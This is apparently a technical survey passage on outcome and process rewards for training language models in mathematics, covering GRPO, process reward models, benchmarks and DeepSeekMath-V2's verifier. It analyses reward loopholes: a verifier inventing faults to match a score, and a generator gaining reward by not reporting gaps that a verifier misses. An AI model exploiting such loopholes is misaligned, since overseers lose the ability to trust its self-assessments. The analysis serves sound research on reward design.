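The comparison between rewarding answers and rewarding steps predates RLVR. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two ways. For process feedback, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. For outcome feedback, it repeatedly wrote its own solutions and was trained on those that reached the right answer. Both versions chose their answer by majority vote over 96 attempts.

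| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a step error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then own solutions with right answers | 20.2% | 12.1% |

The two kinds of feedback gave nearly the same accuracy but different rates of bad steps. But those rates are noisy. The outcome-trained model's rate is 7.9% if both annotators had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough. The outcome method discarded wrong solutions, whereas GRPO lowers their probability.

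They also trained a reward model only to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its predictions matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out the answer. Replacing the answer check with this model's scores as the reward lowered the rate of step errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. So, at least in mathematics, a reward model trained on many examples labelled only by their final answers can still favour good steps.

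Lightman and colleagues later used harder competition problems and found that step labels had a clear advantage over final-answer labels. This advantage was in training reward models to pick the best of 500 solutions, not in training the solver. They also tried giving each solution a single label based on whether all its steps were correct. Those labels worked noticeably better than final-answer labels, which suggests that final-answer labels did worse partly because they marked solutions as correct when flawed steps led to the right answer.

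To see whether right answers come with better reasoning as RLVR training goes on, Wen and colleagues repeated the training of the 32-billion-parameter model and had their judge read its solutions at intervals. The share of right answers whose reasoning the judge approved rose slowly from the earliest steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flaws.

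Ding and colleagues got a different result with a 7-billion-parameter model and the same collection of problems. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers that the language model Qwen3-32B judged to have flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The two studies used different models and different judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Even if the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stays at 30%, that doesn't refute the theorem. Suppose accuracy rises from 20% to 60%, and valid reasoning always reaches the right answer. Valid solutions then rise from 14% of all attempts to 42%, as Wen and colleagues predict, while flawed solutions with correct answers rise from 6% to 18%, as the critics predict. But the example conflicts with Wen and colleagues' other expectation, that invalid reasoning will reach the right answer less and less often.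 Its success rate rises from 7% (6 in 86) to 31% (18 in 58).

Ding and colleagues think solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are of some use early in training, because the model can progress from them to valid ones. When they penalised such solutions from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better.

Two studies of small models offer at most suggestive evidence. In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found that a 0.5-billion-parameter model made fewer errors in its steps after training on final answers. On the problems that only the trained model solved, about 85% of its solutions were free of errors, compared with 0% for the base model. But the 0% is true by definition, because they counted a solution as free of errors only if its answer was right. The language model that labelled the errors was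 also only 57.8% accurate on a test set. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared mixtures of process and outcome rewards and found that solutions were most often valid when 90% of the reward came from the steps.

### One reward for every step

GRPO does not do *credit assignment*, which means working out which steps deserve the reward. Like the older algorithm REINFORCE, it gives every token in a solution the same signal, as described in the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). If a model writes nine valid steps and makes a mistake in the tenth, training lowers the probability of all ten.

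Over enough samples, much of this averages out. A valid step will appear in more right solutions than wrong ones, so on balance training makes it more likely. Averaging requires more samples, though, and theorists disagree about how much that matters. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare learning from a total score with learning from a score for each step. According to the later *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), they proved that the two need the same amount of data up to a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps, as long as the data cover the relevant situations well enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* derives a gap of about $n/\ln n$ for training a verifier on solutions with $n$ steps, which means 6.7 times as many examples for 20 steps and 21.7 times as many for 100. The results are compatible, since $n/\ln n$ grows more slowly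 than $n$, but needing 20 times as many examples may be impractical even if a theorist can ignore that factor.

Some methods assign credit more finely without step labels. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes VinePPO, which samples several continuations from a point partway through a solution and averages their rewards. The advantage at that point is the reward the solution earned minus this average. This advantage measures promise, as described earlier, so it can assign credit specifically to an invalid step.

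Suppose a solver simplifies 16/64 by striking out the sixes. Half the continuations from just before that step reach the right answer, and all of those from just after it do. The solution ends in 1/4 and gets a reward of 1. The step that strikes out the sixes gets an advantage of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and everything after it gets 1 − 1 = 0. The finer method therefore gives the credit to the one wrong step, whereas GRPO would have spread it over the whole solution.

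### Groups with nothing to compare

If all the attempts at a problem earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability of this for a group of $G$ attempts, each right with probability $p$:

$$p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

When training compares the rewards for several attempts at the same problem, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong. With groups of eight, this almost never happens on a problem the model solves half the time, but it happens 34% of the time on one it solves one time in eight, and 92% of the time on one it solves one time in a hundred. Little is lost when every attempt is right, but when every attempt is wrong, the model gets no help from the reward on the problems it most needs to learn.

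These problems can make up most of a training set. Agrawal and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model got every attempt wrong on 41.7% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and on 79.2% of those in the harder DAPO-MATH. After one pass through the training data, the figures were still 39.3% and 77.5%. The penalty for drifting from the reference model continues to act on such groups, so they can even undo some of what the model has learned. (As the audits of answer checkers showed, some of these groups may also contain right answers that the checker rejected.)

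GRPO scores each solution relative to the others sampled for the same problem, so when all eight reach wrong answers, the model gets no training signal. If the model can't yet solve the problem validly, only a flawed solution that reaches the right answer by luck can change this. If one of the eight is such a solution, its advantage is +2.65.

Easier problems help a model learn step-by-step reasoning when only final answers are rewarded. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a task in which the model gets two chains of linked points, jumbled together, and a starting point on one of them. It has to name the end of that chain, and only the final answer earns a reward. Guessing between the two ends is right half the time. The researchers prove that a very simple one-layer model still learns to walk along the chain one link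 at a time, and that it can then handle longer walks than those it mostly trained on.

This happens only if enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. Without them, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. The proof covers a toy model with several simplifying assumptions, but it shows that a reward for answers can teach correct intermediate steps even when a guess would often have earned the reward.

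### What answer rewards have achieved

Training on final answers has produced large practical gains. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about a year this training took language models from poor results to near-perfect ones on competitions such as the AIME, which ask for a final answer. Small models now do well too. In tests by Taşaltı and colleagues, Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters solved 75.4% and 84.5% of the 2026 AIME problems in a single attempt, if they had enough room to finish writing.

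With 1,000 possible answers to each problem, guessing can't account for such scores. The exam also took place only weeks before these models were released, which left little time for its problems to get into their training data. These models also learn from worked solutions and other material, so the scores aren't due to outcome rewards alone. But if outcome rewards mainly taught models to reason badly, it would be hard to explain why models trained with them have improved so much on new problems. The premise-by-premise argument is wrong as a general prediction about mathematics with checkable answers, but it is still a valid warning about the hardest problems in a training set and about right answers that rest on bad steps.

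Proofs have no separate answer to check. Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with the same statement, so an answer checker would give them all the same reward. Shao and colleagues therefore consider outcome reward inapplicable to theorem proving. They also report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs.

Shao and colleagues found that such models also often accept incorrect proofs, even when the flaws are obvious. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the mistakes. One would expect this, since models aren't rewarded for noticing gaps in a solution that reaches the right answer. This weakness also makes them less useful as judges of one another's reasoning, unless they get some training in finding errors. Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score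 proofs, trained a verifier on the scores, and then used its verdicts in place of the final-answer check that proofs lack.

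## Learning to score steps from human labels and sampled continuations

A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution. Developers usually build one by training an ordinary language model on a large set of labeled steps. Getting the labels is harder than setting up the network. They have to come either from people, which is slow and expensive, or from a program that estimates a step's quality by sampling continuations from it and checking how they turn out.

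### From one score per step to one score per solution

A PRM reads the problem $x$ and the steps $s_1, \dots, s_t$ written so far, and returns a score for step $t$:

$$r_t = \sigma\big(f_\theta(x, s_1, \dots, s_t)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the language model, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A language model normally ends in a layer that produces a probability for every next token. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number, and took its value at the last token of each step as the score. Lightman and colleagues kept the usual layer and trained the model to produce the label as the next token. Both methods score every step in a single pass over the solution. In most PRMs, a step's score depends only on the text up to the end of that step,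 so a correction on the next line can't change the score of the line it corrects.

The usual training loss is the cross-entropy. If $y_t$ is the label of step $t$, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the loss for a solution is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \big[\, y_t \log r_t + (1 - y_t) \log(1 - r_t) \,\big]$$

The loss on a correct step is 0.05 if its score is 0.95 and 3.0 if its score is 0.05. If steps of a certain kind are correct 80% of the time, a score of 0.8 gives the lowest loss on them, so a well-trained PRM's scores behave like probabilities. The labels determine which event those probabilities describe.

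Ranking whole solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into one number, commonly their product or their minimum. The two can differ greatly. A solution with twenty steps that each score 0.95 has a product of about 0.36 and a minimum of 0.95. A solution with nineteen steps at 0.99 and one at 0.40 has a similar product, about 0.33, but a minimum of 0.40. The products are similar because many slightly low scores can reduce a product as much as one very low score, whereas the minimum depends only on the lowest-scoring step.

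In theory, the product of the step scores is a better way to rate a solution than their minimum if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. Training on labels that stop at the first error teaches a model to estimate roughly this probability. In practice, Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two methods. Choosing solutions by the product gave the right answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 77.6% for the minimum.

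### What 800,000 human labels bought

For PRM800K, labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive one also had to make progress. Labellers saw the final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one approach. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

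A PRM learns very little from labels on obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. These had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM, which had therefore misjudged at least one step. The researchers collected labels in ten rounds and retrained the PRM between rounds. In a smaller simulation, they estimated that one label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. However, a PRM trained mostly on wrong-answer solutions learns comparatively little about solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps.

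They then had a model based on GPT-4 write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. The PRM chose one solution per problem, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. An outcome-trained model, which learned only from whether final answers were right, did slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The ranking was the same on 234 questions from recent American school exams and mathematics contests, with 100 solutions per question. The PRM scored 72.9%, the outcome-trained model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

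The other model was trained on different data, with far more solutions, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. The controlled experiment with smaller models is better evidence, and step labels gave better results there too. Lightman and colleagues explain the result by credit assignment. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error, so labeling an attempt "wrong" provides little information unless the label also shows where the error is.

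The 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but two published examples still show what a PRM can and can't do. One problem asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The solver got it right about once in a thousand attempts, and the PRM ranked a valid derivation of the answer, −√3, highest. In another problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. The PRM accepted a solution that incorrectly counted five favourable outcomes in 30, one per colour, and answered 1/6. The correct answer is 1/3, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved and returning either one works.

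### Labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, did without human labels by using Monte Carlo labels, which measure a step's promise. If the $N$ continuations, written by a second model called the completer, end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$, and $a^*$ is the reference answer, the label comes in two forms:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least one } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

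Wang and colleagues used eight continuations. If six reach the right answer, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

| Step | Valid? | Continuations that succeed | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary step in a problem of medium difficulty | yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "The sixes cancel, so 16/64 = 1/4" | no | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| "tan 100° = sin 100° / cos 100°" | yes | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

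The last row is what one would expect from the solver that solved tan 100° + 4 sin 100° once in a thousand attempts. Writing the tangent as a quotient is a correct first step, but it hardly makes the problem easier. If the chance of success stays at 0.1%, there is a 99% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step is labeled "wrong", because the label estimates one particular solver's chance of succeeding from that point rather than the correctness of the step.

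Drawing more continuations doesn't cure this. It makes the soft label a more precise estimate of the same chance, and it makes the hard label more lenient. If the completer recovers from a certain mistake with probability $p$, the mistake gets a hard label of 1 with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

For $p = 0.1$ this is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64. Wang and colleagues saw this problem when they compared their labels with their own marks on 160 steps from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. With four continuations per step, 86% of the hard labels were right, and that share fell as they added more continuations. The 86% also comes from easy problems, where the completer rarely fails to reach the right answer from a valid step.

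The method still produced useful PRMs. Wang and colleagues used theirs to choose among 256 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With it, one 70-billion-parameter model reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 40.4% using an outcome-trained model and 39.4% using a majority vote. Their PRM also beat one trained on the human-labelled PRM800K dataset. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to the human-labelled solutions coming from a GPT-4 model, whose writing differed from that of the models they were testing.

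Sampling continuations is cheaper than paying people to label steps, but it still takes computation. Eight continuations from every step of a 16-step solution make 128. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced this number with OmegaPRM, a system that finds the first error by binary search. If a 16-step solution has a wrong answer, OmegaPRM samples continuations from step 8. If any reaches the correct answer, it treats the first eight steps as correct and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. Four rounds locate the error with 32 continuations. In general, for $M$ steps and $k$ continuations from each step tested, the total falls from $kM$ to about $k \log_2 M$. They also stored the continuations in a tree so that later searches could start from them, and collected over 1.5 million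 labels.

The search is exact only if, as Luo and colleagues assume, at least one continuation succeeds from every step before an error and none succeeds after it. Suppose the error is in step 5, and one continuation from step 8 repairs it. The search moves on to steps 9 to 16 and never returns to step 5. Checking every step would have mislabeled a few steps after the error, but the search discards the half that contains the error.

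### Testing the scores on the steps themselves

All the results so far measure a PRM by the final answer of the solution it picks. *ProcessBench* (December 2024) tests step verification directly. Zheng and colleagues collected 3,400 solutions, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (the last two are of olympiad standard). A verifier has to give the position of the earliest error or report that there is none. In one example, the problem is to find the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and arrives at cos 28°. The correct identity is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ), which gives n = 152. The verifier gets credit only if it identifies the step with the false identity, not for just detecting that the solution is wrong.

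If $a$ is the share of flawed solutions in which a verifier finds the exact first error, and $b$ is the share of sound solutions it passes, its score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a + b}$$

A verifier that passes everything has $b = 1$ but $a = 0$, and scores 0.

The collection also gives an estimate of how often solutions with correct final answers contained errors. Zheng and colleagues sampled equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Among those with right answers, annotators found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from open models from 2024, some with only 1.5 billion parameters, so the steep rise with difficulty is more likely to hold for newer models than the percentages themselves.

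The ready-made PRMs of the time did poorly. Math-Shepherd scored 31.5, and the best scored 42.1. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The general-purpose GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained for the task, scored 61.9, and o1-mini, which reasons at length before giving a verdict, scored 87.9.

A month later, Song and colleagues built *PRMBench* to measure which kinds of error PRMs miss. They tested 25 models on 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, in nine categories that include redundancy, circular reasoning, contradictions between steps, missing conditions and theorems used outside their scope. The overall score combines performance on correct and incorrect steps. People scored 83.8. The best model, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2, scored 68.8, the best open PRM scored 68.2 and Math-Shepherd scored 47.0.

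The open PRMs averaged 50.5 in the redundancy category, but a PRM trained to detect invalid steps should pass a step that is valid but redundant. They averaged 95.3 in the category of alternative solutions to the same problem, but those solutions contain no errors, so a model that passes everything gets full marks, as several did. The reference labels are also imperfect, since people checking a 10% sample accepted a little over 92% of GPT-4o's alterations as correct. The solutions come from PRM800K, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves out models trained on that dataset when it uses the benchmark.

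### Human, judged and sampled labels compared

Zhang and colleagues work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and several of them also worked on *ProcessBench*. They first built a PRM the *Math-Shepherd* way, with about 500,000 problems and eight continuations per step. This PRM did not beat a simple majority vote. To find out why, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources. The judge in the third row is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger language model that read each solution and marked its steps. The third column gives the percentage of right answers when the PRM chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven collections.

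| Source of the labels | Training examples | Best of 8 | *ProcessBench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

PRM800K, the human-labeled set, produced by far the best step verifier, even though it is the smallest set and covers only MATH problems, which are easier than half of *ProcessBench*. Some of the lead may come from shared conventions, since the human labels in both collections stop at the first error. The second and third rows differ only in their labels, so they make a cleaner comparison. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels passed only 54.4% of the sound solutions, while the one trained on the judge's labels passed 95.4%. We would expect this gap if many valid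 steps in hard problems were labeled 0 because the completer couldn't solve the problem from there.

The two kinds of automatic label have different weaknesses, so Zhang and colleagues combined them with a *consensus filter*. They kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on the location of the first error. About 40% of the 860,000 examples remained, and a PRM trained on those did about as well on *ProcessBench* as one trained on all the judge's labels. Filtering a larger set of 3 million examples left 1.5 million. Hard and soft labels gave similar results on unfiltered data, but hard labels were much better on the filtered data. Requiring more than one of the eight continuations to succeed before labelling a step correct made the results worse, presumably because it labelled more valid steps as wrong.

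The final released PRMs, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, scored 73.5 and 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. The larger one also scored 68.2 on *PRMBench*, which a different group built, so its lead over earlier PRMs doesn't depend on a benchmark from its own developers. The results on both benchmarks date from early 2025.

### What best-of-N selection rewards

The three lower rows of the table above rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences in the best-of-8 column are small, and all four PRMs score below the 66.2 from majority voting, so the exact order may not be meaningful. But the two tests can be expected to conflict, because best-of-N selection counts a choice as a success if its final answer is right. A PRM that correctly gives a flawed-correct solution a low score gets no credit for doing so, and its best-of-N score falls if the solution it prefers has a wrong answer.

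Zhang and colleagues argue that tuning a PRM for best-of-N results pushes it towards judging answers. They examined the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* that have a right answer but a wrong step. On the 259 from Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd's PRM located the error 14.7% of the time and the one trained on PRM800K 28.2%, compared with 56.0% and 64.5% for their own PRMs. They also found that four widely used PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step, which contains the final answer, in over 40% of solutions. Because the lowest score largely determines both the minimum and the product of the step scores, those PRMs were selecting solutions mainly by their answers.

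Tuning may not be the only cause of this pattern. A PRM with Monte Carlo labels has learned to estimate the chance of success, which at the last step is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It would therefore rely on the last step even without being tuned for best-of-N selection. Consistent with this explanation, the team also found that for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, the last score alone ranked solutions better than the product or the minimum, while for PRMs with human or judged labels, the product and the minimum did better. Suppose the chance of success along a solution runs 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 as the solver gets past the difficulties. The product is 0.16, which counts the early uncertainty several times over, although the solver has overcome it by the end.

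### Scores meant to guide a search

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rewarding Progress* that whether it is a fault for a step score to measure promise depends on the score's purpose, which for them is to help a solver reach right answers. A solver may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to get there, so they prefer a score that encourages such steps when they help to one that penalizes them as bad mathematics.

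They do object to using the plain chance of success. In *beam search*, the solver keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, writes several possible next steps for each, keeps the most promising results and repeats. Suppose it has room for one more. Partial solution A had a 60% chance of success, and its new step lowers this to 55%. Partial solution B had 30%, and its new step raises this to 50%. Ranking by chance of success keeps A, although the step just taken there was a bad one. Setlur and colleagues therefore add a measure of *progress*, the change that the step makes:

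$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of success from the partial solution $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after adding step $a$. The progress is −0.05 in A and +0.20 in B. (In reinforcement learning this quantity is the advantage of a step.)

The less obvious part of the proposal is *whose* chance of success to use. A very weak solver fails from everywhere, so no step makes a difference. A very strong one succeeds from everywhere, with the same result. Setlur and colleagues measure progress with a separate solver, the prover, which needs to be good enough to benefit from a good step and weak enough to suffer from a bad one. A convenient prover is the original solver with $K$ attempts and a perfect way of picking the best. If the solver succeeds with probability $Q$, this prover succeeds with probability

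$$1 - (1 - Q)^K$$

If a step raises $Q$ from 0.1 to 0.2, the gain is 0.10 for the solver, 0.17 for a prover with two attempts, 0.25 with four and only 0.03 with 32, because a prover with that many attempts nearly always succeeds anyway. Four attempts also worked best in their experiments with small Gemma models. For their largest solver, with 27 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than one of the solver's own size.

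Beam search guided by both quantities was more than 8% more accurate than using an outcome-trained model to select among complete solutions. It also needed less computation for the same accuracy, by a factor of 1.5 to 5 according to the paper's abstract but 5 to 10 according to its results section. The paper also used the same scores as rewards in training.

Setlur and colleagues are right that a search should be guided by the chance of reaching a correct answer, since that is its goal. When Zhang and colleagues' 72-billion-parameter PRM picked the best of eight candidates at every step, it averaged 66.6, hardly better than the 66.5 that an outcome-trained model of the same size achieved by choosing among eight complete solutions. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that estimates of future success would guide such a search better than judgements of the current step.

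A success-based score still does not show whether a step is correct, because it counts striking out the sixes as progress. Problems arise when developers train a model to estimate either correctness or the chance of success and then report its score as the other. One remedy is to estimate both. In their survey of process reward models, Zheng and colleagues describe BiRM, which separately estimates whether the steps so far are correct and how likely they are to lead to success.

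### Cheaper and cleaner labels

A model can learn to score steps without any step labels. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model only on whether whole solutions are right and derives *implicit* step scores from it. On MATH, these scores beat a baseline in the style of *Math-Shepherd* with less than 1/38 of its training data, and adding Monte Carlo step labels did not improve them further. Despite these results, scores learned this way can be poor at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two such PRMs, both called EurusPRM, and they scored about 31 on *ProcessBench*. Even on grade-school problems, they recognized fewer than half of the error-free solutions as correct.

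Other researchers keep the labels and try to clean them. Besides discounting successes that come from a later correction, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* trains the PRM in rounds and lets it revise doubtful labels when its confidence is high. This can remove random noise, but it's less clear whether it can fix mistakes that recur throughout the labels, since a PRM that has learned such a mistake will be confident about it. In ActPRM, another method in the survey by Zheng and colleagues, people label only the steps on which the automatic signals are uncertain. That saves money, but people wouldn't label a step such as cancelling the sixes, which would look certain because all eight continuations succeed.

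Another approach is to create errors on purpose. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build faulty solutions in which the location of the first error is known. The labels therefore don't depend on whether a solver happens to reach the right answer, and developers can control the type and position of the error. It is still unclear whether these errors resemble the ones models make on their own. If they don't, a PRM could learn to recognise features found only in the constructed errors.

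*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes back to labels for whole solutions, but has the verifier write out its reasoning before predicting whether the outcome is right. The verifier earns a reward when its prediction is correct. A verifier that checks the steps properly should predict better, so the reward should strengthen step checking without any step labels. This argument rests on the explicit assumption that the validity of the steps determines the outcome, which is false for a flawed-correct solution. A verifier that spots the cancelled sixes and therefore predicts a wrong answer misses the reward it would have earned by overlooking them.

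## Language models that read a solution and criticise it

A *critic* is a language model that reads a solution, writes out its objections and then gives a verdict on the steps or on the whole. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example from an olympiad solution that uses the polynomial $r^k + r^{k-1} + \dots + r - k$. The solver claims that every root other than 1 has absolute value below 1. The critic objects that for $k = 2$ the polynomial is $(r - 1)(r + 2)$, which has the root −2, and that the rest of the case depends on the false claim. A PRM could only have given the step a low score, but anyone can check this objection by multiplying out two brackets. (The claim is actually false for every $k$ from 2 upwards. If $|r| \le 1$, the powers of $r$ can add up to $k$ only when each of them equals 1, so all the other roots have absolute value above 1.)

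Written objections can also help a model do better on a second attempt. Wang, Singh and colleagues took 877 solutions to AIME problems in which critics had found faults, and had the model that wrote them start again from scratch. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also told what was wrong and how serious it was. The original solutions had the right answer 57.6% of the time, but the study didn't test retries without feedback, so it's unclear how much identifying the faulty steps contributed on its own.

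A PRM gives the same solution the same scores every time. A critic draws its words at random, so a second reading may find an error that the first missed. A critic can also write a short program during a check and read the output. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter critic to reason in words and run code for every step before answering yes or no. A model trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer without any written check scored 60.0 on *ProcessBench*. The critic scored 75.2 with one reading and 80.5 when the researchers averaged eight. Alibaba's best PRM, which is ten times as large, scored 78.3. Most of the critic's gain came from reasoning in words. With eight readings, a version that only reasoned in words scored 78.8, and one that only wrote and ran code scored 69.6.

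Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, needed even less data. They had a reasoning model criticise solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. These contain about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the whole collection. On *ProcessBench*, critics trained on them scored up to 8 points higher than PRMs trained on about a hundred times as many labels. The training seems to have improved how the models carried out the checking more than their mathematical ability. Without it, the same models often solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, gave verdicts in the wrong format, or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. However, the filter compared only the verdicts, so it could keep critiques that reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

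### Paying a verifier for its reasons

The gap between verdict and reason caused more trouble in DeepSeekMath-V2, the system of November 2025 in which Shao and colleagues trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to mark whole proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs for them. Mathematicians then scored a random sample on three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof that justifies every step
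- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that relies on a published result without proving it can't score 1. The verifier reads the problem and the proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score $s'$. If the mathematicians' score is $s$, the verifier earns

$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

as long as its response follows the required format, and nothing otherwise.

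This reward has a loophole. Suppose a proof that √2 is irrational starts from √2 = a/b in lowest terms, derives a² = 2b², concludes that a is even, and stops. It scores 0 because it never shows that b is also even, which would complete the contradiction. A verifier that wrongly calls a² = 2b² an error and gives the proof 0 still earns the full reward of 1. The loophole exists only for flawed proofs, where an invented fault can support the right score.

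To close it, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score the verifier's analyses as well, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. They trained a second model on these scores, the *meta-verifier*, and multiplied its rating into the reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

The false objection to a² = 2b² should now earn little or no reward, even when the score given with it is right. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier produced both quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly, so the true improvement may be smaller.

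### A reward for honest self-assessment

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for a proof generator. Shao and colleagues also wanted the generator to recognise its own mistakes, so they had it follow each proof with an assessment in the verifier's format. Let $s$ be the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the score the generator gives itself, and $m$ the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. If the format is right, the generator earns

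$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The highest possible rewards, with $m = 1$, are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a failed proof, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 if it reports the failure and 0 if it claims success. But a better proof always earns a higher reward than an accurate report on a worse one, so the generator can't do well by writing bad proofs and reporting that they are bad.

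This depends on the verifier scoring proofs correctly. If the verifier misses a gap and gives the proof 1, a generator that reports the gap and scores its own proof 0.5 receives a reward of at most 0.88, while one that does not report it can receive 1. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the generator, which requires labels for increasingly hard proofs.

Shao and colleagues automated the labelling, on the idea that confirming a fault is easier than finding one. The verifier writes several analyses of each new proof. When an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis stands if most of those checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault is confirmed in any analysis, the proof gets 1. Any other proof goes to a mathematician or is dropped. This procedure replaced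 human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. But if all the analyses miss a proof's faults, the proof enters the training data with a score of 1, which trains the verifier to overlook the same faults again.

### Sixty-four checks and the contest results

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and analyses each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores, pairs each with eight of its analyses (preferably ones that found faults), and writes a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. It repeats this up to 16 times and stops early if a proof passes all 64 analyses.

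| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Mathematicians |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Mathematicians |
| Putnam 2024 | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Mathematicians |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's DeepThink on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | Mathematicians |
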